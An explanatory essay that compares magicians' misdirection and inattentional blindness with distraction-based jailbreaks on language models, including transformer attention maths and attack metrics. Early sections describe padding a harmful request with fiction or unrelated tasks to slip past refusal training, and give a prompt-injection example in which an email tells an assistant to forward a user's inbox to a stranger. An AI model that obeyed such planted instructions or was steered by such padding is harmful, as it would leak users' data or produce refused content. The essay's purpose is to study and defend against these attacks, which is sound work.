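# Attention misdirection in humans and distraction-based attacks on language models

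## What does attention mean in a person and in a language model?

Magicians use misdirection to lead spectators away from the method of a trick. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) gives the French Drop as an example. The magician seems to pass a coin from one hand to the other but keeps it where it was. Spectators follow the empty hand, and when it opens, the coin appears to have vanished.

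Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to an attack that outwardly resembles misdirection. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. But a model will sometimes answer such a request when it is surrounded by a lot of other text, such as a piece of fiction or a series of unrelated tasks. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) describes the input in these attacks as a harmful request with text added by the attacker before it, after it or both. The paper reports that the model's attention to the request decreases as the added text becomes more effective.

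Psychologists use "attention" for something a person does, while engineers use it for the output of a formula. The shared word is therefore of limited help in deciding whether the psychology of magic can be useful to people who defend language models.

The magician and the attacker also have different goals. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a distraction is futile if it keeps the audience from seeing the effect. Spectators have to miss the method and still see the coin vanish. The attacker is more constrained, because the model has to process the harmful request well enough to respond to its content and yet not refuse. The surrounding text therefore cannot work simply by hiding the request, since a model that overlooked it completely would write something of no use to the attacker.

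### Attention in people

Psychologists have never settled on a definition of attention. William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what it is, but a 2019 article was titled "No one knows what attention is". Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, identifies "the flexible control of limited computational resources" as the core that most uses of the term share. Wu (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Attention*, adds that a person attends to something when they mentally select it in order to do something about it, such as reach for it, answer it or remember it. This condition rules out cases like the retina responding to some wavelengths of light and not to others, which nobody calls attention.

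The classic evidence for a limit on attention comes from listening experiments. In 1953 Colin Cherry played people two streams of speech at once, one in each ear, and had them repeat one stream aloud. They could do this, but could report little about the other stream beyond basic features such as its pitch. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1958 that the auditory system has a bottleneck and that a filter blocks the unattended stream early, before the listener works out what the words mean. But Neville Moray found in 1959 that people repeating one stream could still notice their own name in the other, which was evidence against such an early filter. Other researchers therefore placed the filter late, after the brain has processed both streams for meaning and has to choose what to act on. The dispute matters for comparing people with models because a late filter would mean that a person can process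 something fully and still fail to respond to it.

Where people look is a poor guide to what they are attending to. The eye sees sharply only at the fovea, a small area in the middle of the retina, so people move their eyes several times a second to point it at whatever they need to see. Psychologists call these shifts overt attention because an observer can see them. Covert attention shifts without eye movement. Michael Posner's experiments in the 1970s separated the two. Participants kept their eyes on a point between two places where a target might appear, and a cue such as an arrow told them which place to expect. In a typical version, the cue was right 80% of the time. Compared with an uninformative cue, a correct one improved performance and a wrong one made it worse, although the eyes had not moved. Lindsay notes that the input to the visual system can be identical in such a task while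 the processing of that input changes. People can also look toward something and fail to report it because they are busy with something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

People direct their attention according to their task or intention, which researchers call top-down control. A stimulus can also draw attention by itself, as a loud bang does, which is called bottom-up capture. These two influences compete, and Lindsay cites experiments in which people told to look at a particular target looked at a more conspicuous distractor instead.

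Attention may not itself be a limited resource. Wu distinguishes the claim that attention *is* a resource from the claim that it *uses* one, as a car uses petrol. Broadbent's bottleneck requires only the second, weaker claim. So a finding that people do worse under load shows that something ran short, but not that it was attention.

### Attention in a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text it has so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats this for each token of its answer.

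The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it slightly. A layer's two main parts are a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, and a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Only the attention heads let one word affect how the model processes another. In the phrase "the bank of the river", they let the model use information from "bank" when it processes "river".

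Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, breaks the work of a head into two steps. First the head computes three new vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector by three tables of numbers fixed in training. It compares the current token's query with the key of each token in the context, and the comparison yields a score. In symbols, the score for token *i* is

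s_i = (q · k_i) / √d

where q is the current token's query, k_i is the key of token *i*, the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the length of the vectors. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large for training to go smoothly. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

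Here exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s, and the sum in the denominator includes every token the head can attend to. Suppose there are three such tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

In the second step, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 30, the head would pass on about 14.2, which is closest to the first token's value but includes some of all three.

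Two properties of the formula recur in work on attacks. The weights of one head always sum to one, so a larger weight for one token leaves less for the rest. Each weight also depends on how much else is in the context. Adding a hundred more tokens with a score of 0 to the example lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.07, even though its score is still 2. Because exp grows quickly, raising that score to about 5.3 would bring the weight back to 0.67. Whether long text draws most of the attention away from a request therefore depends on the scores a trained model produces, which have to be measured.

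### Where the two kinds of attention part

Researchers disagree about how much the transformer's designers borrowed from human attention. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 article, says they drew on attention in the brain's cortex. Millière denies any direct inspiration from cognitive science and calls the label "attention" potentially misleading. Lindsay writes that psychology inspired the spirit of attention in machine learning, but that the implementations do not always follow the biology. For the comparison with misdirection, this history matters less than what the mechanism does, which differs greatly from what human attention does.

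Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads working in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and weights, so the model has nothing like a gaze. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 separate sets of weights for each token it processes. One head may put most of its weight on the previous word while another in the same layer puts it on a name three pages back. Jin, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Window of the Mind*, note that standard eye-tracking measures of reading, such as pauses and backward jumps, have no clear equivalent in a language model. Anyone who reports that "the model's attention to the request fell" therefore needs to say which heads they measured, from which token, and how they combined the results. For each head in each layer, Hu and colleagues add up the weights that the last input token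 gives to the harmful request, then compare the totals with and without the surrounding text.

Human gaze and attention weights overlap somewhat. Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, in *Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (2022), found that how long readers look at words correlates strongly with attention patterns in transformers, mainly in the early layers. Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues, in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), consider such comparisons useful but risky if taken literally. Eye movements are motor behaviour, affected by visual acuity and control of the eye muscles, and a similar distribution of gaze and attention weights does not show that the same mechanism produced both.

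People and transformers also have different capacity limits. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) argue in *From Cognition to Computation* that people have attention because they cannot process everything, whereas a transformer with enough computing power processes all of its input in parallel. A head's attention weights sum to one, which limits how much each token contributes to that head's output, but every token in the context still goes through every layer. Softmax also assigns a nonzero weight to every token within a head's reach, though some models limit certain heads to a window of recent tokens to save computation. Cherry's listeners could say almost nothing about the words in the ear they were not attending to. The nearest counterpart in a transformer is text that the model has fully processed but that has little influence on what it writes next.

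Order also matters in a way that has no exact human parallel. In the usual design, a token can draw only on what came before it. Text placed after a harmful request can therefore change only how much later tokens draw on the request, while text placed before it can also change how the model processes the request itself.

It is harder to say whether a transformer has anything like top-down control. Zhao and colleagues describe its attention as driven wholly by data, because training fixes how the model allocates it. Training does fix the matrices that produce queries and keys, but the model computes new attention weights for every input, and an instruction early in the context can change them for everything that follows. Lindsay finds no obvious top-down component in this and suggests that the closest human analogue is priming, in which reading "hospital" makes a person quicker to recognise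 "doctor". The 2025 article *From generative AI to the brain* proposes bottom-up attention as the analogue instead.

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave language models the Stroop task, in which colour words appear in ink of another colour and the participant has to name the ink. People slow down when word and ink disagree but stay accurate even on long lists. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 91% right on mismatched lists of five words, 57% on ten and 15% on forty, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* (2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. Three models from 2025 performed similarly, and developers have since replaced all five. The study's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, points to the lack of an explicit architecture for executive control, the human ability to stick to a task against a competing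 habit. That may be right, but the drop on long lists is better established than its cause, because the models received the words as images, and trouble reading a crowded image could account for part of the drop.

A token's attention weight, whether high or low, does not prove how much the token affected the model's output. Lindsay warns that attention weights may not explain a model's behaviour as one would expect. A weight sets the share of a token's value vector that a head passes on, but the token's effect also depends on what that vector contains and what later layers do with it.

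### Refusals, attacks and how researchers count them

A model's refusals are learned behaviour. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. In post-training, they use example answers and rewards for good ones to adjust the model toward particular preferences or guidelines, as *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (2026) outlines. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. The model produces a refusal token by token, like any other answer, and researchers have traced much of this behaviour to one direction in the model's internal activations, called the refusal direction. Many companies also add separate filters around the model, but most of the attack research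 tests safety training.

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants an instruction in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the instruction competes with the user's request. For example, when a person asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, one email might contain text telling the assistant to forward the others to a stranger. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection here, because forwarding email is not harmful in itself and the user might ask for it on another day. The model has to recognise that this instruction came from someone other than the user. Distraction could play a part in either attack, but evidence that it stops a model from refusing harmful requests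 does not automatically show that it also draws a model away from the user's task, or the reverse.

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under that attack. If a model fulfils 2 of 100 harmful requests when they stand alone and 40 of the same 100 inside the attacker's surrounding text, the attack success rate is 40%, against a baseline of 2%. The rate depends on choices that vary between papers, including what counts as fulfilling a request and how many attempts are allowed. Counting every answer that contains no refusal gives a higher rate than counting only answers that would actually help someone do harm. An attack that works one time in ten on a given request will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a paper that needs only one of the ten tries to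 succeed will report a higher rate than one that allows a single try.

Detectors need a different measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each input a score, higher when the input looks more like an attack, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless input. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a harmless input, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

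AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a company using the detector must still choose the score that triggers an alarm. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 catches all three attacks but also flags one in three harmless inputs. Even a low false alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs will raise about eleven false alarms for every attack it catches.

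## How do magicians stop people from noticing the method?

To discover how a trick works, a spectator has to see the method, remember it and realise that it produced the effect. The magician only has to prevent one of these steps. Kuhn and colleagues therefore divide misdirection into techniques that act on perception, on memory and on reasoning. They wanted categories that match processes psychologists already study. Earlier classifications, mostly written for performers, sorted techniques by what the magician does or by how strongly they work. The magician Arturo de Ascanio, for example, ranked techniques by strength. The weakest split the audience's attention between the secret and something harmless, and the strongest turn both gaze and attention away from the secret entirely.

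### Perception, memory and reasoning

The table gives the main subdivisions of their scheme, with an example of each.

| Category | What the magician acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What spectators attend to | A technician chases an escaped duck while someone else takes the other ducks out of the box |
| Perception | When they attend | The magician hides an object just after a joke or a climax |
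| Perception | How much attention they can spare | A spectator has to count the face cards as the magician deals |
| Perception | Whether they could see the method at all | The magician turns, and his body blocks the view of a hand going into a pocket |
| Memory | Forgetting | A spectator writes a word on a dull scrap of paper and later forgets having written anything |
| Memory | Misremembering | The magician says afterwards that the spectator shuffled the cards |
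| Reasoning | Why spectators think an action happened | The magician reaches into a pocket for a scarf and leaves a hidden prop there |
| Reasoning | What they think the action was | The magician pretends to pass a coin to the other hand |
| Reasoning | What they assume about magic shows | The magician has prepared several endings and picks the one that fits |

Suspense can direct attention without any instruction to look. A magician holds a coin in one hand and announces that it will vanish at the third tap of a wand. Everyone watches the coin, and at the third tap the wand disappears instead. The magician waits for the third tap partly because the movement is by then too familiar to be interesting. A spectator could counter this misdirection by choosing to watch the wand. Kuhn and colleagues separate such techniques from ones that would fool even a fully attentive spectator, such as camouflaging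 the ropes in a levitation.

Memory misdirection can work on someone who saw everything that happened. Suppose a magician has predicted a card. The spectator cuts the deck, and the magician waits before returning to the result. By then the spectator is no longer sure which card they cut to. The magician recaps the trick so far and names the predicted card as the one they chose.

In the French Drop, spectators see a hand close and infer that it holds a coin. Magicians strengthen such inferences with what they call convincers, such as tapping the empty fist on the table while secretly tapping a real coin underneath, so that the fist sounds full. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026) reviews 55 studies of magic, including a 2023 experiment in which a magician pretended to throw a coin into the air. More viewers saw the imaginary coin rise and vanish when a matching sound accompanied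 the gesture.

Some techniques act on several mental processes at once. In the Egg Bag trick, an egg appears and disappears inside a cloth bag. The magician pretends to sneak the egg under his arm, then shows that the bag is empty. The audience thinks the egg is under his arm and takes little interest in the bag, where the egg is hidden in a secret compartment. Magicians call this decoy a false solution. Kuhn and colleagues list it under attention, because people stop watching for alternatives, and under memory, because people with one explanation in mind are more likely to forget others.

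False solutions also impair reasoning. In 2016, Thomas and Didierjean showed people a card trick with a simple secret: all the cards were identical. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that hearing an unlikely explanation just once was enough to keep participants from finding the real one. Even after the experimenters ruled out the false explanation and invited participants to look for another, 80% failed to find the real one.

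### Do people see the method if they look at it?

The simplest explanation of misdirection is that spectators miss the method because they are looking elsewhere. Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler tested this in 2005 by tracking the eye movements of 20 people while Kuhn performed a trick live. He put a cigarette in his mouth the wrong way round, picked up a lighter, noticed the mistake and turned the cigarette. While turning it, he dropped the lighter into his lap. He then opened his hand to show that the lighter had gone, and at that moment dropped the cigarette. It fell in full view against his dark shirt, yet only two of the 20 reported seeing it.

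Where people looked made little difference to whether they saw the cigarette fall. During the fall, nearly all of them, including the two who saw it, were looking at similar places, usually the hand that had held the lighter. When Kuhn repeated the trick, all 20 saw the cigarette fall, but only four moved their eyes to it. The repeat is stronger evidence, because the two people who saw the fall the first time are too few to compare with the 18 who missed it. In the repeat, the same people looked at much the same places as before but went from missing the cigarette to seeing it. The most likely explanation is that they had moved their covert attention, which can shift while the eyes stay still.

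However, the fall was too quick to test the idea fully. Barnhart and Goldinger (2014), in *Blinded by magic*, note that the cigarette was visible for about 140 milliseconds, while an eye movement takes at least 150 to plan and carry out, so nobody could have noticed the cigarette and then looked at it in time. In 2008 Kuhn, Tatler and two co-authors used a video in which it was visible for 240 milliseconds. According to Barnhart, Costela and colleagues (2019), in *Microsaccades reflect the dynamics of misdirected attention in magic*, 43% of viewers missed it, and again it made no difference where they were looking when it began to fall. But those who had seen it looked sooner at the hand that had dropped it, so their attention seems to have moved there before their eyes did. The live audience had missed the cigarette about twice as often, so such percentages describe particular performances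 rather than the general strength of a technique.

People might also claim to have seen something they had only worked out. To check this, Kuhn and John Findlay used a similar trick in 2010 and digitally removed the falling lighter from one copy of the video. Nobody who watched that copy reported seeing the lighter fall, though 40% correctly guessed, when prompted, that the magician had dropped it. So viewers could tell what they had seen from what they had guessed. The experiment also showed that people can miss the lighter even when looking at or near the relevant part of the scene.

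Barnhart and Goldinger designed a trick that did not depend on such reports. In their videos, a magician covers a coin with a napkin, lays a second napkin on the other side of a mat, and puts an upside-down cup over each. While he shows the inside of the first cup to the camera, the coin slides across the mat in full view for about 550 milliseconds and stops under the second napkin. The video ends before the magician reveals anything, and the viewer has to say where the coin is. Of 33 students who saw the trick without preparation, 18 gave the wrong location.

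Halfway through the coin's slide, the students who noticed it and those who did not were looking at similar places. Over the whole slide, though, those who noticed were more likely to have looked at the space the coin crossed. Looking there may have helped them see the coin, or seeing the coin may have drawn their eyes there.

In the 2019 experiment, Barnhart and colleagues showed 61 students the same videos but told them that the coin might move. They also asked the students to remember an arrangement of coloured dots that appeared inside the first cup just as the coin was sliding. About half of the students had to keep their eyes on the dots. Participants still named the coin's final place correctly in 94% of trials, with no reliable difference between those who had to hold their gaze and those who could look around. They had also received practice and feedback, so the warning alone may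 not explain the improvement. But people could evidently see the coin while looking at and thinking partly about something else, once its movement mattered to their task.

Looking directly at the method is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for noticing it. Spectators do not realize this. In a 2018 study, Ortega and colleagues showed people four tricks. Those who spotted a method were more likely than the others to believe they had looked at the critical area, but their recorded eye movements showed that most had seen the method in peripheral vision.

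People may also retain some information about a method they did not notice. Kawakami and Miura compared people's reports of a trick's secret event with an implicit association test, which infers mental associations from how quickly people sort items. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that the test revealed more about the event than the conscious reports did. If other laboratories confirm this, it will support the idea of a late filter, in which people process some things they cannot report.

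### The magician's gaze and hands

Magicians have long taught that spectators look where the performer looks. In 2009 Kuhn, Tatler and Geoff Cole filmed two versions of a trick in which the magician drops a lighter while moving his other arm as a distraction. In one version his head followed the arm, and in the other he kept looking toward the lighter. People missed the drop more often when his head followed the arm, and they spent less time looking at where it happened. Hergovich and Oberfichtner (2016), in *Magic and Misdirection*, point out that both versions contained other distractions, so the experiment could not show whether gaze works by itself. A magician who looks at the lighter may also help people see it, which would produce the same difference.

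In 2011, Cui and colleagues found that seeing the magician's face did not help the trick. Their participants watched 100 videos of a magician tossing a coin between his hands, with some of the tosses faked. A black rectangle hid his face and shoulders in half of the videos, and participants reported more tosses in those. Hergovich and Oberfichtner object that the rectangle, which covered about 17.5% of the picture, may itself have affected viewers. They add that the magician made eye contact instead of following the imaginary coin with his eyes, and that making people see a toss that never happened is a different task from making them miss a real event.

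Hergovich and Oberfichtner tested misdirection cues separately and in combination, using a cups-and-balls routine. The magician slipped a ball into a cup, leaving it visible for a fraction of a second. They made this secret fairly easy to spot because they couldn't have measured a cue's effect if the trick fooled everyone without it. Each of 120 participants saw one of five versions, in which the magician gave no cue, made eye contact, glanced to the side, showed something conspicuous at the side, or combined the glance with the conspicuous object. Every kind of misdirection, including the social cues alone, made people more likely to miss the method. The combination had the strongest influence on where they looked.

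The evidence on hand movements is weaker. The magician Apollo Robbins suggested to Otero-Millan and colleagues that a curved hand movement draws the eyes away from a hidden object better than a straight one. In their 2011 experiment, viewers' eyes were more likely to leave the place of the secret action after a curved movement, as Robbins had suggested. But people can miss what they are looking at and notice things elsewhere, so this shift of gaze is only indirect evidence that viewers also missed more.

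Cole, who had worked on the 2009 study of gaze, later found no effect of either gaze or motion on the French Drop. *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic* (Cole and Millett, 2023) reports six online experiments on this trick, each with 96 people split evenly between two versions of a video. The trick fooled 12 of 48 viewers when the magician's gaze followed the empty hand, and 14 when he looked at the hand with the coin. It fooled 9 of 48 whether or not his head was hidden. It fooled 11 when only the empty hand moved, and 9 when both hands moved equally. The magician Teller had suggested tensing the hand that appears to take the coin, but the trick fooled three viewers when the hand was tensed and nine when it was not.

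Cole and Millett explain that the French Drop needs no misdirection of attention because the approaching hand hides the coin as it drops into the palm, so even a spectator who stares at the right place cannot see it. This explanation would reconcile their results with those of Hergovich and Oberfichtner, whose ball was briefly visible, because gaze can only matter when seeing the method depends on attention.

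However, Cole and Millett's experiments are too small to rule out a modest effect. With 48 people in each group, they would probably have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. Cole and Millett also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the two gaze experiments, these favoured "no effect" by only a little over two to one, and researchers usually want at least three to one before counting such a result as evidence. The performances were also not very deceptive, since only 21% of viewers in the first five experiments believed the coin had changed hands. In *Magically deceptive biological motion*, Phillips, Natter and Egan (2015) compared an experienced magician with a novice and found that expertise plays a major role in how well the French Drop deceives.

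### Timing, patter and repetition

Magicians try to carry out the method when spectators are paying less attention. Spectators relax after a joke or a climax, and the performer Slydini also used his posture to relax them, leaning forward to create tension and back to release it. Magicians also carry out the method before the trick seems to have begun. For instance, a magician who pretends to eat a lighter gets rid of it before raising his hand to his mouth.

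Kuhn and Tatler's cigarette trick used timing, because the cigarette fell just as the audience discovered that the lighter had gone. But surprise, movement and the magician's gaze all acted at that moment, so the experiment could not separate their effects. In 2016, Wiseman and Nakano recorded when people blinked during a trick and found that spectators tended to blink together, around the secret actions rather than the apparently impossible events. This fits the idea that attention relaxes when the magician needs it to, but it does not prove that blinking made anyone miss the method. The evidence for humour came from magicians' experience, and Rensink and Kuhn knew of no experiments on it when they surveyed the field in *A framework for using magic to study the mind* (2015).

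Patter, the magician's spoken presentation, was almost as neglected. Rensink and Kuhn wrote in 2015 that researchers had largely ignored verbal cues. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have since tested patter in Three-Card Monte, a routine in which spectators try to keep track of one card among three. A fully visible mark identified that card. How often people noticed the mark did not reliably change whether the magician's story matched the cards' movements, contradicted them or was absent. The researchers suggest that patter may be unnecessary when the sleight of hand is good enough. Their result does not settle whether patter works when it gives spectators something demanding to do or makes them laugh.

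A magician's words can affect what people remember. In a 2005 experiment by Wiseman and Greening, participants watched a video of a magician who appeared to bend a key with his mind and then put it on a table. Half of them also heard him say that the key was still bending, and they were more likely to report that they saw it bend on the table.

Magicians advise repeating innocent actions but never repeating a trick. Ascanio called the first part conditioned naturalness. If a magician really passes a coin from hand to hand a few times, the audience should accept the false pass that follows. Barnhart and Goldinger tested this by showing 34 other students three videos in which the coin stayed where it was, before the one in which it moved. Only 6 of them (18%) missed the movement, compared with 55% of the students who saw no preview, which is the opposite of the effect magicians expect.

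Barnhart and Goldinger explain this with perceptual load theory, which holds that people notice more outside their main task when that task is easy. After three videos, viewers knew they only had to remember where the coin was, which left them with spare attention. But after every video the experimenters had asked where the coin was, which told viewers what to watch. A magician would avoid asking that question, so the result is weaker evidence against repeating a trick on stage than against repeating it in this experiment.

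The rule against repeating a trick has better support. All 20 of Kuhn and Tatler's spectators saw the cigarette the second time, and in the 2008 study people who knew the method beforehand detected it more often. But some tricks exploit the visual system's tendency to fill in the hidden parts of objects rather than depending on attention, and spectators can still experience these illusions after learning the secret. In 2020 Svalebjørg and colleagues similarly found that, for tricks that give a strong impression of empty space where something is hidden, learning the secret did not significantly lower people's ratings of how magical the tricks were.

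### The dispute over a science of magic

Lamont, Henderson and Smith argued in 2010 that a "science of magic" is itself an illusion. They complained that psychologists misunderstand conjuring theory, and that the distraction in a typical experiment has little to do with what magicians mean by misdirection. The complaint has some merit. In Lamont and Wiseman's 1999 account of conjuring, misdirection includes managing suspicion as well as attention, because a spectator who never sees a method may still suspect it. An experiment that counts how many people saw a cigarette fall doesn't measure suspicion. The editorial *The Psychology of Magic and the Magic of Psychology* mentions Lamont's further doubt that magic has enough structure for anyone to explore its components systematically, and acknowledges that its authors disagree among themselves.

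Rensink and Kuhn accept that misdirection is more than distraction, but they consider the two related. Magicians use their gaze to move attention much as psychologists use pictures of faces in the laboratory. Rensink and Kuhn answer the doubt about structure by pointing out that chemistry and biology also began with rough classifications, and that people once doubted whether those fields could have better ones. They would define the field by the wonder people feel at an apparently impossible event, rather than by current tricks, which change with fashion. They do not promise that a science of magic will succeed. The experiments on gaze use tricks to study attention, so they would remain informative even if magic had no general laws.

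Cole and Millett dispute a different assumption, that magicians have special insight into the mind. A performer may sincerely believe in a technique that contributes nothing. In a 2020 study by Pailhès and Kuhn, 91 magicians rated the factors behind a particular card trick's success and ranked a time delay and a distraction highest. When the researchers varied these two factors, neither made a difference. Other performers credit psychology for effects they produce with hidden compartments. Cole and Millett also tested a suggestion attributed to the illusionist Derren Brown, that hearing or reading the syllable "king" inside another word makes people think of that card. They had 600 people read instructions to choose a high card. Of the 294 whose instructions included the word "thinking", 61 chose a king, compared with 59 of the 306 whose instructions did not.

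In *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects*, Garcia-Pelegrin, Wilkins and Clayton (2022) found that magicians with more than five years of experience recognised sleights of hand as deceptive more often than non-magicians did. Less experienced magicians had no such advantage. This result is compatible with Cole and Millett's criticism, because magicians can recognise a sleight without having a correct theory of why it fools others.

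The research on misdirection has weaknesses. De Lucas and Duñabeitia consider it well supported that where people look can differ from what they notice, because several laboratories have found this with different tricks. But of the 17 studies of attention and misdirection in their review, they rate only three as relatively strong in method, nine as raising moderate concerns and five as raising substantial ones. Across all 55 studies in the review, the median sample was 50 people, and 22 of the studies came from the United Kingdom.

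## Why do people miss things in plain view?

A magic trick works on spectators in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which one made them miss the method. Experiments on inattentional blindness use simpler scenes. Researchers give people a task, show them something unexpected while they do it, and then ask whether they noticed anything unusual.

### The cross and the gorilla

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock coined the term "inattentional blindness" and described their experiments in a 1998 book. Participants saw a large cross flash on a screen and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a small shape appeared with the cross, and the experimenters asked whether participants had seen anything besides the cross. In a last trial, participants ignored the cross and looked only for the shape. They typically saw it, so it had not been too faint or too brief to see.

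People missed the shape more often when it appeared exactly where they were looking. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) summarises the results: about 25% missed the shape when they were looking at the cross and the shape was slightly to one side, but about 75% missed it when the cross was to one side and the shape was at the centre of their gaze. They may have suppressed whatever was at the centre in the effort to attend elsewhere. People still usually noticed a smiley face or, like Moray's listeners, their own name, though not their name with one letter changed.

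Simons and Chabris wanted to know whether people would also miss something large that stayed in view for seconds. In the 1970s Ulric Neisser had superimposed films of ball games and of a woman carrying an umbrella, and only 6 of 28 viewers who were following one of the games noticed her. But everyone in Neisser's film was partly transparent, so sceptics could attribute the result to the strange picture. Simons and Chabris made 75-second videos, some transparent and some ordinary. Three players in white and three in black passed basketballs, and after about 45 seconds either a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. Viewers counted the passes of one team. Half of them had the harder task of keeping separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes.

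Of the 192 viewers, 46% missed the event. Viewers noticed it more often in ordinary video, but a third of them still missed it. Each combination of video and task had only 12 viewers, so the overall rate is much more reliable than the rate for any single version. In the best-known version, viewers count the white team's passes in an ordinary video and a gorilla appears. Five of the 12 noticed it. Another 12 people watched a video in which the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of them noticed it. Noticing the event was only weakly related to errors in the count, so the viewers who noticed it had not simply neglected their counting.

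### What the task makes relevant

Viewers noticed the black gorilla 58% of the time when they counted the black team's passes, but only 27% of the time when they counted the white team's. The umbrella woman wore pale colours unlike either team's, and viewers noticed her about equally often whichever team they followed. Psychologists explain this by attentional set, which is what a task makes a person treat as relevant. Viewers following the white team had to ignore black figures, which made them more likely to miss the gorilla.

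In 2001 Steven Most and colleagues moved the test to a computer display, where they could control the colours. People counted how often either the black or the white shapes bounced off the edges of the screen, and ignored the other colour. Hults, Ding and colleagues report in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) that people who followed black shapes were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey object than a light grey one, and that the pattern reversed for those who followed white shapes. About 30% missed a red cross, although nothing else on the screen looked like it. Most and colleagues discuss such experiments in *What you see is what you set* (2005).

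A much larger experiment found a stronger effect. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, showed 977 people an unexpected black or white shape while they counted the bounces of either the black or the white squares. When the shape matched the colour of the squares they were counting, 29% missed it, compared with 87% when it matched the squares they were ignoring. These experiments compared a colour people followed with one they ignored, so they do not separate the effect of resembling what people follow from the effect of resembling what they ignore.

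People can notice a conspicuous object even when it doesn't fit their attentional set. The Medical Republic's *Actually, you probably would see that gorilla* describes an experiment in which people counted moving dots while another object crossed the screen. Only 21% noticed the object when it moved at the same speed as the dots and had the colour that was harder to spot. Nearly everyone noticed it when it moved five times as fast and had the colour that was easier to spot.

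In the best-known test of professionals, from 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it, as some spectators of magic tricks look directly at the method.

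Radiologists can also fail to report medically important abnormalities, which they have less reason to ignore than a gorilla. In a later experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes; 33 radiologists failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass was outside the chest wall, while the nodules they were looking for would have been inside it.

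Technology that helps people concentrate on a task can also make them miss things in plain view. In one study, medical students and junior doctors guided a probe through a model head to find a bulging artery. Nine of the ten who worked without image guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, compared with only 14 of the 40 who had some form of guidance. The guidance did make them faster and more precise. The groups were small, but Hults and colleagues found a similar pattern in two of the three other studies of such displays.

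### How demanding the task is

Nilli Lavie's load theory offers a different explanation, based on how much of a person's perceptual capacity the main task uses. Lavie proposed it to settle the dispute between early and late filters. The theory holds that perception has a limited capacity but that people cannot choose to leave any of it idle. An easy display leaves spare capacity, which goes to irrelevant things whether the person wants it to or not, so any filtering has to happen late. A demanding display uses up the capacity, so irrelevant things get little processing from the start. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* calls inattentional blindness a direct consequence of this. The theory predicts that people will miss more unexpected things as the display becomes more crowded or harder to make out.

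The gorilla experiment supports the general idea that busy people miss more, but not the details of load theory. The event was noticed by 64% of viewers with the easy counting task and 45% of those with the hard one. Most of that difference came from the transparent videos, where noticing fell from 56% to 27%. In the ordinary videos it fell from 71% to 62%, which could easily be chance. Keeping two counts also gives viewers more to remember without changing what is on screen. Lavie later separated this kind of load from perceptual load, and argued that a burden on memory makes people *more* open to distraction because they need memory to keep to their priorities. But viewers with the harder counting task noticed the event less often.

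A study of surgeons and surgical trainees found that load made participants less likely to notice some objects but not others. All of them watched a video of an operation, and some also counted the movements of two instruments. Three of the 39 who counted noticed a swab at the edge of the scene, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. About 90% of each group noticed a suture in the centre. Hults and colleagues caution that people who had spotted one object might have looked for more, so only the first can count as unexpected.

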